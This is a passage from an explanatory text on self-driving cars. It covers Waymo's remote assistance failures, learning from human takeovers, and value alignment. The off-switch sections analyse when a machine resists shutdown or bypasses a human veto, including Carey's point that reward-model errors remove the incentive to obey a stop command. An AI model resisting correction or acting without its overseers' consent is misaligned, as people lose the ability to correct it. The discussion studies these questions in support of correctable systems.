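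The cars already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some stoppages may have happened away from those signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count of stoppages is probably more reliable than the count of cars, since one car can stop several times.

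People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes. The city's emergency staff could not get through to Waymo either. They called its first-responder hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo blamed these delays on the same surge.

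Waymo's account fits the queueing arithmetic, but outsiders can't fully check it without the number of requests, the number of staff on duty and the waiting times. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a state hearing in January, the company's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed first responders. That may be accurate for emergency vehicles, but it gives little information about the rest of the traffic.

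Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Staffing was clearly part of the problem, but the software also requested help with a rule it already had, and the cars blocked the road while they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that whether a car should be classed as highly automated depends partly on what it does while waiting for an answer. He wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop.

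Waymo has since changed the software so that, in a regional power cut, the company can tell the whole fleet what has happened and cars don't need to request help at dark signals. This removes one cause of simultaneous requests. An earthquake would bring others, including blocked roads and perhaps a failed phone network. A car that can get out of the way without help would cope better with all of them.

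California has also responded. An earlier version of Senate Bill 1246 required one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A fleet of 1,000 would have needed 200 workers, enough for the power cut in the example above but far more than the 33 who are busy in an ordinary hour. The governor signed the bill in September 2026. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists no such ratio in its summary of the law. From July 2028, companies must instead send technicians to cars that block traffic and have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, though extra capacity won't shorten the queue if no remote worker is free.

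### When the car asks and the person is wrong

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

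The senator's office suggests that a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence might have contributed to the error. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain it. Investigators have not yet determined the cause.

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible for a suggested path, because the car can detect a cyclist in the way and reject it. Rejecting a dangerous answer is much harder when the car requested help because its own software was uncertain. A developer could require a second person to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each person is wrong once in 100 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. Requiring a second person would double the staff time and lengthen the wait.

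### Turning takeovers into training data

A takeover also shows the developer where the policy needs to improve. The policy drives while a trainer watches. When the trainer expects trouble, they take over and steer out of it, and the system records what the car observed and what the trainer did. Those pairs of observations $o_t$ and human actions $a^H_t$ join the training set $D$:

$$D \leftarrow D \cup \{(o_t, a^H_t)\}$$

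The developer retrains the policy to copy the actions in the enlarged set, and the loop starts again.

These examples, like those for Gigapixel's student, come from situations that the policy itself got into. This matters because, as Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell explained in 2011, a policy that only copies recordings has a worst-case number of mistakes that grows with the square of the task's length. If an expert labels the situations the policy reaches, that number can grow in proportion to the length instead, provided that mistakes are recoverable. For a trip ten times as long, the worst case would then be ten times as many mistakes rather than 100 times as many.

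A takeover can also serve as the reward signal. In 2018, the British company Wayve used reinforcement learning to train a car to follow a lane on a 250-metre private road. The policy earned reward for the distance it travelled before the safety driver intervened. When the wheel was held straight, the driver had to intervene 11 times along the road. After 11 training episodes, which took about 15 minutes, the best policy completed the road with no interventions. The result shows that a few takeovers can teach a simple skill, but there was no other traffic, so it gives no evidence about junctions.

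Human corrections have also helped train robots outside driving. In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to train robot arms on tasks such as assembling parts, while a person corrected them. On most tasks, the arms reached near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and on average they succeeded about twice as often as policies trained by imitation. The person intervened often at first but hardly at all by the end. Huihan Liu and colleagues had earlier built Sirius, a system that learns from corrections people make while robots are at work. They reported success rates on real robots 27% higher than with the best competing method.

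Sirius also gives less weight to the moments just before a human takes over, since those probably contain the mistake that prompted the takeover. Without a step like this, a policy that copies the whole recording would learn the mistake along with the correction.

A robot arm can safely fail dozens of times in an afternoon, giving a trainer many chances to correct it. A driving policy becomes harder to correct as it improves, because its mistakes become rarer. If it makes one serious mistake every 10,000 kilometres, a trainer travelling at 50 km/h will watch for an average of 200 hours to correct it once. In Mackworth's vigilance experiments, volunteers' attention declined within half an hour. A company can collect data from a large fleet on when human drivers take control, but it still learns only from mistakes that somebody noticed.

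### Is the pair better than its better half?

Adding a person to a good machine can make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This average loss was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to beat both partners where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI where the AI was better. Decision-making tasks showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, had significantly better results.

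Arithmetic shows why it is difficult for a person and a machine to share decisions. Suppose a machine answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 23% of questions, and the machine is right in about 83% of those cases. If the person has the final say, they must choose correctly in at least that share of disagreements for the pair to match the machine alone. The pair would score 87.5% if the person tossed a coin to settle each disagreement, and 99% if the person always chose correctly.

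That kind of judgement takes practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and finds that most gave participants little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. There was tentative evidence of better results in studies that told people whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns, so the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

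The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly concern people who receive advice from a machine, whereas in remote assistance the person advises the machine and has seconds to do it. The finding about feedback probably still applies, so a remote agent who wrongly says that a school bus isn't loading should be told about the mistake. Waymo's letter describes monthly coaching based on a sample of past events, which would catch some errors but could miss many rare ones.

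In its own comparison, Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. This suggests that a driverless car supported by remote staff is safer than a person driving alone, but the comparison can't separate the staff's contribution from the car's.

Waymo records every exchange between a car and a human agent, so it could use its logs to study when human help is useful. For each answered request, reviewers could compare the agent's answer with what the software would have done unaided, and judge both against what the recording later showed. They could then use the cases where the two differed to identify which questions are worth sending to a person.

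## Keeping autonomous systems compatible with human values

Remote staff can tell a self-driving car whether a school bus is loading, but they can't decide in advance how to weigh every passenger's delay against the risk of frightening a cyclist. Designers can't list every such trade-off either. Value alignment researchers therefore want a system that stays useful in situations its designers did not foresee and that people can still correct when it gets a trade-off wrong.

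Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work into verification, validity, security and control. The paper grew out of a 2015 conference and supported an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. For a car, verification could mean proving that it never crosses the line at a red light if its camera reads the light correctly. Validity concerns whether that is the right requirement. It was the wrong one for the Tartu policy, which drove round the line. Security keeps outsiders from tampering with the car, and control lets people fix it after it has started driving.

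Russell and colleagues recommended research on systems that learn values while they operate, because nobody can write down all the relevant preferences. Stuart Russell developed the idea in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn them from human behaviour.

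### Three ways to learn what people want

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recordings of people acting, and an assumption about how well they choose | A reward function that explains the recordings |
| Preference learning | People's choices between pairs of examples | A reward model that scores new examples |
| Assistance game | Possible goals with their probabilities, and a model of how a person would pursue each | A policy that helps while it learns the goal |

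Behaviour cloning copies what a driver did, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would make it sensible. A common version, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, assumes that people usually choose the better action and make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. After observing action $a$ in state $s$, it updates the probability of each candidate set of reward weights $\theta$:

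$$P(\theta \mid s,a) \propto P(\theta)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b;\theta))}$$

$Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $\theta$ is right, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose a driver stays behind a cyclist. Waiting is worth 2 points more than overtaking to a careful driver, and 1 point less to a hurried one. With $\beta = 1$, the careful driver waits 88% of the time and the hurried one 27%. If the driver is equally likely to be either type at first, seeing one wait raises the probability that the driver is careful to 77%, and seeing three independent waits raises it to 97%.

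Preference learning suits behaviour that people can judge but not demonstrate. As *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) explains, people rank or compare outputs, a model learns to predict their choices, and its scores then serve as the reward. The usual formula gives the probability that a person prefers drive $A$ to drive $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R(B) - R(A)\right)}$$

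where $R$ is the learned reward. Developers have used this method to train ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini.

How well a policy learns from human feedback also depends on what the raters judge. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) used human judgements of simulated drives through an intersection and a U-turn. A policy trained on separate judgements of performance and safety did better on both than one trained on overall preferences, although the test covered only ten drives per method across three training runs.

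*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses of preference learning. Raters can mistake a bad answer for a good one, which rewards deception. Scoring one response at a time discourages a system from asking what the user meant.

An assistance game makes the person a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced one form of it. The person and the machine receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on both their actions, but only the person knows $\theta$. Both therefore gain when the person makes clear what they want and the machine learns it. A driver might leave an unusually wide gap to show the car how much room to give cyclists. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would misread that gap because it assumes the driver acts as if alone.

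### When a machine should accept a veto

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. The machine in the game can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let a person veto it.

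If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting at once yields $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average. A person who knows the action's value will allow it when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so deferring to that person yields $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the machine considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

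People make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$ in either case, deferring yields

$$0.8(1-e)\times 10 - 0.2e \times 20 = 8 - 12e$$

Deferring beats acting at once only while $e$ is below one third. This limit depends on how confident the machine is. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and deferring yields $9.9 - 10.1e$, so even a 2% error rate makes deferring worse. Acting without deferring can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

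A human may wrongly veto good actions and wrongly allow bad ones at different rates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. In this example, if both error rates are the same, wrongly vetoing good actions loses twice as much value on average as wrongly allowing bad ones, because good actions are much more common.

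The calculation also assumes that waiting loses no points and that switching off is safe. If waiting loses $c$ points, the person's error rate has to be below $(4-c)/12$ for waiting to be worthwhile, so when $c$ is 4, even a perfect supervisor isn't worth waiting for. A car about to hit something has no time to wait for a person's decision, and a car that switches itself off in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco.

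Deferring can also be a mistake when the machine knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

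| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user. Telling the user which kind of code it is would raise the average to 2 and let the user make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial fixes, such as giving the user more information or allowing limited communication, sometimes make the best assistant defer less. A remote helper with one blurred camera view is in a similar position to the user.

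### When the person cannot correct the machine

The machine uses its own estimates to decide whether to defer to its supervisor. Suppose it gives an action a 99% chance of being good when the true figure is 80%, and its supervisor errs 10% of the time. It calculates an expected payoff of 9.7 for acting and 8.9 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected payoffs are 4 and 6.8, so deferring would have been better. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the reward model can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command in this way.

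Making the machine less confident helps only up to a point. A machine that is too uncertain cannot choose which action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the more options it has, the more value it loses by being made to defer. Designers need accurate estimates, which are hardest to get in situations they did not foresee.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a case where the person can't correct the machine at all. A person and a robot are halfway through building one of two shapes. Shape A needs a block at the side next, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot starts by giving A a probability of only 0.2. It assumes that someone who wants A always places a block at the side, and that someone who wants B does so half the time. When the person places a block at the side, the probability of A rises from $b$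 to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b} = \frac{0.4}{1.2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it adds a block on top and completes B, the wrong shape. If the person starts with the top block instead, the robot adds the side block and again completes B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, the person has no move that leads to A.

Their remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would then place the top block, which only B uses, so placing the side block means A. They prove that one exchange is enough in games where every goal has a move that distinguishes it from the others, and they test the method on simple block-building. Under this assumption, the robot can misread someone who wants B but places the side block without thinking about it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the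 robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to maximise the person's utility. Nobody has a reliable way to train a system to do this. The paper proposes modifying whatever goal a system has so that the system accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small, fixed set of safety objectives to keep the off switch working.

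### The same behaviour, different values

A driver who speeds may value time highly or underestimate the danger. Recordings of the driving fit both explanations, but a helpful car would hurry for the first driver and slow down for the second. In the extreme case, a person who always chooses the best action under reward $R$ behaves exactly like one who always chooses the worst under $-R$. Preferring the simpler explanation is not enough to identify the correct one, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

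Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about how people make mistakes, some of which they can check by other means. For example, a driver who slows down after being told the crash rate was probably misjudging the risk. A machine only needs to know enough about someone's values to choose between the available actions. A car can brake for a child without knowing whether its driver misjudges the risk or accepts it, if both explanations favour braking.

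A policy trained on a learned model of human values depends on that model, which can fail in new situations like any other network. If raters compared only uneventful drives, the reward model may learn that gentle braking is good and give a low score to an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian. A policy trained on those scores can exploit the learned reward as easily as a handwritten one. The system could defer in unfamiliar situations, but it would have to detect them using a model trained on the same limited data.

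### Whose values count

The off-switch game has one person, but a car's decisions affect passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, and regulators set rules on behalf of the public. Suppose passing close to a cyclist saves a passenger time worth 1 point and frightens the cyclist, a harm of 3 points. If the passenger's interests have weight $w$ and the cyclist's $1-w$, the pass is worthwhile only when $w > 0.75$. Watching the passenger and the cyclist can show how much each gains or loses, but not what $w$ should be. Giving the passenger a veto doesn't help the cyclist, because the passenger's approval is evidence only about what is good for the passenger.

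Pooling people's preferences hides their disagreements. If 60% of raters prefer brisk driving and 40% prefer gentle driving, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of brisk driving. It would fit the same difference if every rater had a slight preference for brisk driving and chose it 60% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward always drives briskly, so the 40% never get the gentle driving they prefer. The car can offer passengers a setting for comfort, but it can't do that for the distance it leaves to pedestrians, who may never have been among the raters.

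*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that if some values can't be measured against each other, the "true utility function" that an assistance game is designed to estimate does not exist. Spreading probability over many utility functions would not solve this, because the method still assumes that one of them is correct. The paper also argues that what people do is not evidence of what a machine ought to do.

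This is a good objection to the claim that a machine could discover the right trade-off by observation. A trade-off still has to be made, since waiting behind the cyclist is also a trade-off. Somebody has to set the weights or limits openly, and Russell and colleagues asked in 2015 whether national standards should govern such decisions. Passengers and cyclists can both object to a legal minimum passing distance through politics, which they can't do with a number inside a reward model.

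### Helping to build an unknown house

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with about 20 or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in a version of Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, using ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

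PPO could build a house when it knew the plan, but as an assistant it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points. The shared reward also depended on what the person did, so it was a poor measure of the assistant's own choices. The best of several modified versions built 7% of the house. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by keeping the person from building.

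AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero's network to also predict which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

The simulated person has to behave like a real one. Models that built houses as efficiently as possible were much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play. The next table compares AssistanceZero with assistants trained by imitation, using that model. In every case the finished house matched 90% to 93% of the plan.

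| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Further trained to copy an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

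The result shows that an assistance game with a very large number of goals can be solved, and that the assistant can help real people. But the assistant was built on the assumption that the goal was some arrangement of blocks, drawn from a collection of similar houses. Misplaced blocks were also easy to remove. Each house had one plan and one person, so nobody disagreed about the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full preference learning, which is hard to apply when raters must judge single steps such as moving left.

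### Asking when the answer matters

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested applying assistance games to language models, and Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) did so in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their system, REVOIR, lists possible meanings of a request and simulates how the user would answer a question if each were the intended one. It asks the question only if the expected improvement in its next action outweighs the downside of asking.

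On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking first would bring no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results may not hold for people, who can be vaguer or lose patience.

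Theory also sets a limit on what learning can achieve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who both adapt over many rounds. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Learning can also be slow. The bound on the average shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two players share a code in advance. Traffic law provides something like a shared code, since drivers don't have to learn from experience what a red light means.

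### Limits outside the learned policy

Developers can also keep some requirements out of the learned policy, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did with the hard constraints on their planner. The policy then chooses only among the actions that a separate program permits:

$$a = \arg\max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[Q(s,a;\theta)\right]$$

$A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in state $s$, and the average is over the possible human aims $\theta$.

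Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017, is a well-known set of such limits. It requires a car to keep enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes hard. For a following car at speed $v_r$ and a leading car at $v_f$, the minimum gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The following car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the leading car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. With both cars at 50 km/h, a reaction time of half a second, and values of 3, 5 and 8 m/s² for $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$, the gap is 19 metres. If worn brakes gave the following car only 4 m/s², it would need 25 metres, and a car that kept to 19 could crash while obeying the rule.

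A regulator can read this formula, argue about its numbers and test whether a car complies, none of which is easy with a neural network. Much of traffic law is harder to formalise. Russell and colleagues point out that even a literal rendering of the law would work badly, because lawmakers expect people to apply it flexibly, using values they already have. Rules can also conflict and may leave no permitted action, so the program needs a priority order for the rules and a fallback.

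Fixed limits therefore work best for a few serious harms that designers can define and sensors can detect, while learned preferences are better for choosing among the many acceptable ways to drive. The stop command belongs with the fixed limits. Carey argues for systems that obey it as long as one small, verified module works, even if their prior or reward function is wrong. In a car, that module would have to bring the vehicle to a safe place instead of just cutting the power.

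### What has been tested outside simulation

Preference learning has been by far the most widely used approach, but that use has been in chatbots. The driving experiment with separate safety judgements used real people's opinions of simulated drives. AssistanceZero was tested with real people in a simulated world, and REVOIR with simulated users.

In 2018, Haoyang Fan and colleagues at Baidu used a form of inverse reinforcement learning to tune the cost function in a self-driving car's planner, and reported good performance in simulation and on public roads. The method adjusted the priorities of a conventional planner, so the car didn't have to infer an unfamiliar person's aims as it drove.

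Simple limits have the strongest evidence from real roads. Automatic emergency braking acts regardless of what the driver wants at that moment, and the halving of rear-end crashes described earlier was observed in ordinary traffic. That result involves one kind of danger and mostly human drivers, so it doesn't show that a full set of traffic rules would make a learned policy safe.

Human takeovers have also trained policies on real vehicles, as in Wayve's experiment. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), the trainer took over often during the first 10,000 steps, but by 80,000 steps the vehicle completed its training route without help. It then drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle. However, a takeover shows only that the trainer objected. The policy did not have to infer why, or whether a passenger or a pedestrian would have objected too.
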